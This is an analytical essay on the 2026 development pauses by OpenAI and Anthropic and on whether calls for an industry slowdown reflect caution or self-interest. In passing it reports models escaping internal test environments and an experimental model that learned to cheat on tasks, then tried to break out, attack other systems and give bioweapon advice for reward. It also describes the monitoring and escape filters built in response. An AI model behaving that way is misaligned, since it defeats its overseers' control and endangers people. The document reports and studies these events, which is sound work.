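| August, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Open-ended, still on hold on 18 August | Gather evidence that models behave as intended | The same | Later models delayed |
| August, OpenAI | Many research jobs involving Astra | Until each met stricter security rules | Contain a possibly dangerous model | Tests that could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Slower work on Astra |
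| September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Reportedly 11 days | Fix and retest its controls | An incident on 20 September | Undisclosed |
| Autumn, Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Undisclosed | Improve misuse filters and monitoring | Filters below the standard it wanted | Some launches pushed back |
| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Improve security and alignment | No incident, according to Anthropic | A later start, and over 100 staff moved |
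| November, Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days each time | Try out a speed limit | No incident | Slower research after each new model |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident. But right after that incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. When it moved the Astra work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment research first.

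The August holds did little to delay OpenAI's next products. Liu reported that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra was on the market by 11 September. That was no more than five weeks after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the model down.

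The September halt was broader. OpenAI stopped the training run involved in the incident and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It made the restart depend on checking the repair and on further red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system's defences.

Anthropic disclosed its summer pause late. OpenAI described its own pause on 18 August, and the next day Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By then Anthropic had probably paused some of its training because of what its models had done in July. It disclosed the pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also describes the February and April holds.

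Those spring measures went well beyond training. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic's November decision postponed the start of pretraining from November to January, though some news reports described it as a delayed release. The model would have been months from release anyway, and the delay doesn't affect any model already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The release and internal-use holds listed under autumn are separate from this delay. Amodei mentioned them in the same essay but gave no dates and didn't name the models. *Anthropic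 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage.

### Holds that the government ordered or requested

Three other cases involved the US government, so they are poor evidence of the companies' own caution:

- **Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5**, withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July because of export controls.
- **OpenAI's GPT-5.6**, initially on limited release in June.
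- **Cryptography research.** In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. Their joint statement of 5 December announced restrictions on access to their findings, but no pause.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, because the government has shown it can delay a model it dislikes.

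This makes release dates harder to interpret. A developer that waits a month after finishing a model may be testing the model for its own reasons or waiting for officials to look at it. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell which launches it affected. Pauses in training are easier to attribute to the company, because the framework concerns access before release.

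### Late models elsewhere

Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had fewer known holds, and none that clearly counts as slowing for safety:

- **Google** had not announced a training pause by early September, when Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal one.
- **Meta** postponed a model code-named Avocado from March to at least May because it trailed rivals' models in internal tests, The New York Times reported. That delay was about performance.
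- **xAI** still had not released Grok 5 in November, although Elon Musk had once expected it by the end of 2025. Musk's comments that month were about performance. He admitted that another unreleased model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as one of Anthropic's, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK.
- **DeepSeek** was late with the successor to its R1 model in 2025 because training on Huawei's chips kept failing, the Financial Times reported. That was an infrastructure problem, and it began before 2026.

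In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's popularity had left it short of computing power. Siddiqui called this and Altman's talk of slowing down for safety a "double-pause", but OpenAI did not halt sign-ups for safety reasons.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reduced its model's hacking ability for safety but is not known to have delayed the release. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

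### Do the holds pass the three checks?

Applied to each hold, the three checks for a safety motive give these results:

| Hold | Gave something up? | Safety given as the reason at the time? | Other possible causes | Slowing for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training repairs, February and April | Yes | Not in public | Cheating also makes a model less useful | Partly |
| Mythos Preview, April | Yes | Yes | Publicity | Probably |
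| Anthropic's summer pause | Yes | Only afterwards | Public incidents, OpenAI's example | Probably |
| OpenAI's August holds | Yes | Yes | A training run that was going badly | Probably |
| OpenAI's September halt | Yes | Yes, within a week | None obvious | Yes |
| Anthropic's autumn release holds | Yes, by its own account | Unclear | Too few details to judge | Unclear |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Yes | Yes | Criticism, a shortage of staff or chips | Probably |
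| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Little so far | Yes | Publicity | Too early to tell |

None of the companies has published what its holds cost, but we can roughly estimate the cost of Anthropic's November delay. By the end of July, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Liu. If the next model would raise that by a fifth, or $13 billion a year, launching it six weeks late would cost the company about $1.5 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic could make up some of the time later, and larger if customers left for a better model in the meantime.

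Training pauses also free up computing power. A company that is short of chips, as OpenAI was in September, could use them to serve paying customers, and the revenue would make the pause less costly. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused to free up chips, and it announced the September halt only after an embarrassing incident.

The repairs in February and April are the hardest to classify. Anthropic believes that training a model on tasks where it can cheat makes it more willing to do harm. To test this, it trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when doing so earned a higher score. Anthropic therefore had a safety reason to repair its tasks. But customers also dislike a model that fakes success, so a company that cared only about sales would have done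 some of the same work.

The danger from Mythos Preview was at least partly real, though it attracted suspicion because calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

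The timing of Anthropic's delay in November gives some reason to doubt its motives. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that several well-known safety researchers had recently broken with it. A delay was a convenient way to answer these critics. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to working on safety and security. If it wanted only good publicity, it could have announced the delay without moving them.

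Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that at other times it is forced into its choices in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### Why these two companies?

The companies may have slowed because they were ahead, because they were large, because something had gone wrong, or because their founders cared about safety. Comparing these companies with other developers helps a little in telling which explanation is right.

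| Developer | Among the leaders? | Large older business? | Incidents reported in 2026? | Founded with a safety aim? | Known safety pause in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None by early September |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No | None by early September |
| xAI | No | Yes, since joining SpaceX | Unclear | Yes, according to Musk | None known |

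Company size is the weakest explanation for who paused. Google and Meta have far larger businesses outside AI than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have more to lose from a disaster and a delay would hurt them less. Johnson reported that models from both companies were among those that escaped internal test environments over the summer. Yet neither had announced a training pause by early September. They may have paused quietly, as Anthropic did in the spring, or judged their incidents less serious.

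Incidents explain much of the timing. OpenAI began its August holds within weeks of the July incident and its September halt within days of the next one, while Anthropic stopped its riskier training after its own models misbehaved. A researcher who writes as Roon and is widely believed, though not confirmed, to work at OpenAI welcomed the summer pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively." But incidents alone did not lead every company to announce a pause, and they do not explain Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April or, if Amodei's account is right, its delay in November.

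Being ahead fits the table somewhat better, since Meta and xAI were behind and are not known to have paused training for safety, but it doesn't explain Google. OpenAI was also not comfortably ahead in August. According to Liu, its revenue had grown by 18 per cent between the first and second quarters, but investors were disappointed because it was well behind Anthropic. OpenAI acted before Anthropic had told the public about its own pause. It may have felt able to because the models it planned to release soonest were hardly affected.

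The companies' founding aims probably mattered because they shaped the companies' rules and staff. OpenAI's written policy required the August slowdown, and publicly breaking that policy would have been embarrassing. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter about slowing AI development, and Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result. Staff pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people at Google and Meta signed the letter too, and xAI shows that a founder's stated concern for safety is not enough.

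OpenAI and Anthropic were both leaders, were both founded with safety in mind, and both had to account for incidents, so we can't tell from these two companies how much each factor influenced their pauses. A pause by a safety-minded startup far behind the leaders, or a pause after an incident by a leader that wasn't founded with safety in mind, would be more informative than another pause by either company.

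### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise in early trading was about 8 per cent, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is very weak evidence that investors reward caution.

In their six days of trading, the shares had already moved by more than this. They closed the first day at roughly $97, about 17 per cent above their $83 offer price, and fell below $83 within a week. The Reuters figures imply that they had recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement. By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). They gained more in the four days after that morning than in response to the delay.

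Investors also had to consider rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in breaking encryption. The rumours may have alarmed the public, but they also suggested that the company's research was going well. Amodei's essay also proposed rules that would bind competitors. A careful study would subtract the day's movement in similar companies' shares and look at many such announcements, but there has been only one by a listed company of this kind.

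Even if the delay did cause the rise, the reason is uncertain. Investors may have thought that better security made a theft or scandal less likely, or noticed that six weeks would not affect current sales. If the delay caused the rise, it would also be a less convincing example of sacrifice, because shareholders would have gained from it. But Amodei could not have known about the rise in advance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and the companies also describe slowing down as a competitive disadvantage.

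### Were the delays long enough to matter?

A pause can reduce danger by giving a company time to improve its safeguards or by delaying dangerous abilities for everyone. The 2026 pauses did more to give companies that time than to delay dangerous abilities.

OpenAI used its August pause to extend its monitoring. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If an alert is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was false, they are expected to stop the activity. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that these improvements had proved insufficient by September. The two-week pause was evidently too short to fix everything, although OpenAI had kept its largest run on hold for longer. Anthropic built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect.

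Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had criticised its safety policy in 2025, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the companies also needed to use the time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing. Gizmodo was more sceptical and suggested that the companies were presenting themselves as champions of safety without having to take much initiative. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned in August that commercial pressure might cut the slowdown short. Astra came to market within five weeks, which is consistent with that warning, but OpenAI may also have finished the safeguards it needed for a release.

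The holds probably did much less to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of Anthropic's November measures using a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would push back these capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and running experiments during the delay, so the next model may start later but from a better design.

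The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. When such a model can speed up research, each wait delays the improvements it would have made, and those delays build up from one generation to the next. The project's estimates assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period when AI research speeds up:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
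|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Those for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment, so the company could end it at any time.

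Lifland welcomes the shorter wait partly as practice for longer ones. But he and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because they doubt researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to control an AI far more capable than people. On that view, none of the delays in 2026 was nearly long enough. Amodei is more optimistic that the right choices can make the risks very small, so to him a few weeks spent on security and alignment may be worth much more.

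## When leading firms ask everyone to slow, is it caution or self-interest?

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked governments to slow down the whole industry, including their own companies. A company that pauses alone makes a sacrifice, but one that asks for a common rule may gain an advantage if the rule burdens its competitors more. These appeals are therefore weaker evidence of caution than the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made on their own, though a rule can still make people safer when its sponsors benefit from it.

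### How a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if its competitors' costs rise by more. Suppose many small firms make a product at a cost of 10 per unit, and competition between them keeps the price at 10. A large firm makes it for 6 and sells 100 units, for a profit of 400. A new safety rule then adds 2 per unit to the small firms' costs and 1 to the large firm's. The price rises to 12, so the large firm earns 5 per unit instead of 4, and its profit grows as long as it still sells more than 80 units. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples was an industry-wide wage agreement in coal mining, which hurt small, labour-intensive mines more than large, mechanised ones.

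Such rules need public support, and *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes where it comes from. Baptists want the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it shuts their legal competitors. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reasons while the bootleggers profit. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept startups out. But a single AI company can play both parts if its researchers are sincerely afraid and its shareholders would gain.

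Who gains from a slowdown depends on how the rule works. Suppose a follower needs six months of full-speed work to match the leader's current model. If a rule halves every firm's speed, the follower needs a year, so the leader can sell the best model for twice as long. If the rule stops only the leader, the leader loses its advantage in six months.

| Rule | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|
| Every developer works at half speed | The leader |
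| Only models that advance the frontier must wait | Followers |
| Every developer pays for the same audit | Large firms, compared with small ones |
| Only developers above a size threshold pay for audits | Small firms |
| Nobody may release open-weight models | Firms that sell access to closed models |

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), eventually supported a ban on them. These gases cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but for the next twelve years it maintained that the evidence fell short. In 1980 it helped organise an industry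 alliance against further American restrictions. It cut back its search for substitutes once the Reagan administration made such restrictions look unlikely.

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 it backed international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

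The company had commercial reasons to favour the treaty. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2 per cent of its revenue, and were an old product that many companies made. Substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times as much. Limits on supply would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. American officials expected this to bring producers billions of dollars in extra profit, and Congress recovered some of that profit by taxing the chemicals from 1990.

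Historians disagree about how much these reasons mattered. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw regulation as a way to create a market for its substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some European producers suspected at the time that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), is more doubtful that DuPont had such an advantage in 1986. An environmental group had sued to make the American government regulate CFCs, and DuPont had reason to fear American rules that would not bind its European competitors, while a treaty would at least bind everyone.

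Self-interest of one kind or the other explains DuPont's 1986 decision fairly well, since scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. Self-interest explains the March 1988 announcement less well, because in the 20 days between Heckert's letter and the announcement, the evidence changed but DuPont's commercial prospects hardly did. But the treaty already required half of the business to end, so DuPont gave up less by abandoning the rest.

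### What the AI companies asked for

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes second-hand Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one company would merely "change who the front-runner is". That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power and government authority to block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

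On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not purely a staff initiative.

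Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

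Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second step would limit speed, but only if others joined. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If he is right, Anthropic would lose little in a joint slowdown, so asking for one is weak evidence that it would sacrifice much for safety.

Altman and Musk responded favourably, as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). The US government was less interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

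### What they signed

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump had begun to use for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in its text:

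- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may go. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no way of enforcing it. The accord followed a summer of public appeals for restraint, but Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six signatories had already adopted several of the measures.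 Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

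The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in June for a government that could stop unsafe releases. Anthropic may have asked for less because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. But a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without much of the burden would have written a similar bill.

### The regulatory-capture objection

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that every one of Amodei's proposals also benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time and was "not worried enough to delay going public".

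Karpf's most useful criticism concerns the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and banks can be punished if they don't comply. Evaluators whom Anthropic invites have no such power. If they earn much less than the Anthropic staff they work beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts the auditor approved before it collapsed. He would prefer regulators to hold the companies liable for the harm they cause.

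The writer Cory Doctorow suspects the whole industry of self-interest, leaders and followers alike. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he argues that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so each company must keep paying for better models or lose its customers. In his view, the companies would love to stop, but a pact not to compete would be "incredibly, fantastically illegal", and Chinese open-weight models, only four months behind, would take their customers anyway. He says that warnings of a dangerous superintelligence could help them get the government to permit the pact and ban the Chinese models.

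His explanation fits the economics of a race well. Firms in a race to the bottom would all earn more by agreeing to stop, even if none of them cared about safety. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) offers a milder version, suggesting that pacing may be sincere but would also give the leading companies time to deal with the problems that rapid advances have created for them.

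Doctorow's evidence of a plan is weaker. He points out that large technology companies have colluded before, and some did secretly agree not to recruit one another's engineers. But in 2022 a federal judge threw out another of his examples, the claim that Google and Facebook had illegally conspired over advertising. His theory also doesn't explain why researchers who didn't need a cartel, including some who resigned, gave the same warnings as their employers. And the government didn't give the companies what he thought it would have to give them.

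### What smaller developers fear

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, objects on behalf of startups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Fudenberg and Koh cite Horowitz and Doctorow as critics who warned in 2026 that intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

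Startups made a more specific complaint in 2024, when California considered an AI safety bill, SB 1047. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly all startups. The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 140 founders opposed it anyway, arguing that the people who misuse a model should be held responsible, not its developer. Many small companies build their products on models that larger ones give away, and a developer that feared being sued might stop releasing them. A size threshold therefore spares startups the cost of complying with a rule, but they could still lose the models they depend on.

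The threshold still matters because an audit takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million audit would take 0.03 per cent of revenue at a company with $65 billion a year, but a fifth at a startup with $100 million. Amodei's June proposal had a threshold, which counts against the charge that he wanted to burden small competitors with paperwork. But it would not exempt a well-funded startup trying to overtake Anthropic, which is the kind Anthropic has most reason to fear.

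### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A promise by competitors to improve their products more slowly could look like an agreement to limit output.

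Public safety is a poor legal defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering might lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

Regulators have good reason to distrust firms that slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, so that none of them would have to install it before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was right, they used a joint slowdown to keep a safer product off the market.

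AI companies therefore have some reason to be cautious even about useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an investigation may deter them from testing models together or sharing information about dangers. After Anthropic raised the idea of a verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. An article in Lawfare suggests that regulators could reassure the companies by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

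On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed on something, not just that their executives said similar things in public. The law also protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even when they hope it will hurt a competitor. An appeal to Congress is therefore much safer legally than a private promise between Amodei and Altman, whatever their motives.

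Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust waiver that only let competitors exchange test results and incident reports would do little to help them at their customers' expense. If it also let them agree on how fast to train models or when to release them, they would control the same things as a cartel, and someone outside the industry would have to check that each delay served a safety purpose.

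### Testing the motive

Nobody can read an executive's mind, but three comparisons help. A firm that cares about the danger should be willing to slow down somewhat on its own. It should accept rules that bind it more than its competitors. And its view should follow the evidence of danger rather than its own place in the race. The same tests apply to the firms that asked for a slowdown in other races and from other positions:

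| Firm | Did it slow alone? | Would the rule bind it most? | Did its view change with its position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1986–88 | Only after the treaty, when it went beyond the required cuts | Yes as the largest maker of CFCs, but it could sell substitutes | Yes, but the evidence changed too |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, briefly | Depends on the rule | Yes, but the models changed too |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, mostly after incidents | Depends on the rule | Yes, more than once |
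| Musk, 2023 | No | No | No: his worry was older than xAI |

Anthropic does best on the first test. Besides letting evaluators in, it later postponed its next model's training and adopted a 14-day wait for new models. In November Amodei proposed a legal version of that wait, which Parekh describes as a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. A law that made only the most advanced models wait would bind the leader first and help followers catch up, but one that made every developer wait equally long after each new model could let the leader keep its advantage for longer. Anthropic's proposal could therefore be a sacrifice or a benefit, depending on which models the law covers.

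Amodei's view of a pause changed as Anthropic pulled ahead. He now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. That argument is convenient for the head of a company that has since taken the lead. But self-interest does not explain his earlier view well. OpenAI was ahead in 2023, and a pause that applied only to models beyond OpenAI's best would have given Anthropic time to catch up.

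OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023, when it was the clear leader, Altman urged Congress to license powerful models. Two years later, when competitors were much closer, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By summer 2026, when OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue, he was calling for AI development to be paced. The danger had grown by then, which could justify his call for pacing but not his earlier turn against government approval.

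OpenAI's lobbying also conflicts with its public position. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Yet the accord that Brockman signed recommends outside audits. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were also early funders of a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI and has campaigned against Bores. A company that supports a safeguard as a voluntary promise but opposes it as a law probably wants to remain free to drop it.

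Altman announced in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This looks like the sacrifice that Karpf wanted from Amodei, but OpenAI had another way to pay for the race. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

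### When a follower asks for a pause

A firm that is behind can also benefit from a call to slow down. The open letter that Elon Musk signed in March 2023, just after registering xAI, asked for a six-month pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. In November, xAI released its first model, Grok-1, which scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. The pause would therefore have held back OpenAI without stopping any model that xAI was ready to build, and it would have given xAI time to hire staff and buy chips.

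Musk had warned about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a company that could gain from a pause, so he may well have been sincere. In 2024 he also supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI. But he fails the first test, because he started a competitor while asking others to stop. His case also shows why a firm's place in the race is a poor guide to sincerity, because a follower can gain if the leader has to stop and a leader can gain if everyone has to slow down.

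Opponents of a slowdown have financial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them, so both would probably lose money if development slowed. Huang's statement at the White House that safety and innovation do not conflict deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's claim that they do.

### When a selfish rule makes people safer

A rule's effect on safety does not depend on why a company asked for it. Suppose a joint slowdown costs customers $10 billion in higher prices and later products, most of which ends up as profit for AI companies. Whatever its sponsors' motives, the slowdown is worth having if it cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, because it then prevents an expected $20 billion of harm. If it cuts the chance by only 0.05 points, it prevents an expected $5 billion of harm and is not worth having.

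The CFC treaty worked well. Governments strengthened it until it had ended nearly all production, and the World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment expects the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. DuPont's support, whatever the reason for it, made the treaty easier to pass. But the industry's interest in selling substitutes also did harm, because many of the new gases strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those as well.

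Lawmakers can also remove some of the private gain, as Congress did with its tax on CFCs. For AI, they could make the wait apply to the leader's models first, and charge the companies a fee to fund evaluators who answer to a regulator. Those evaluators could report a problem without worrying that Anthropic would withdraw its invitation.
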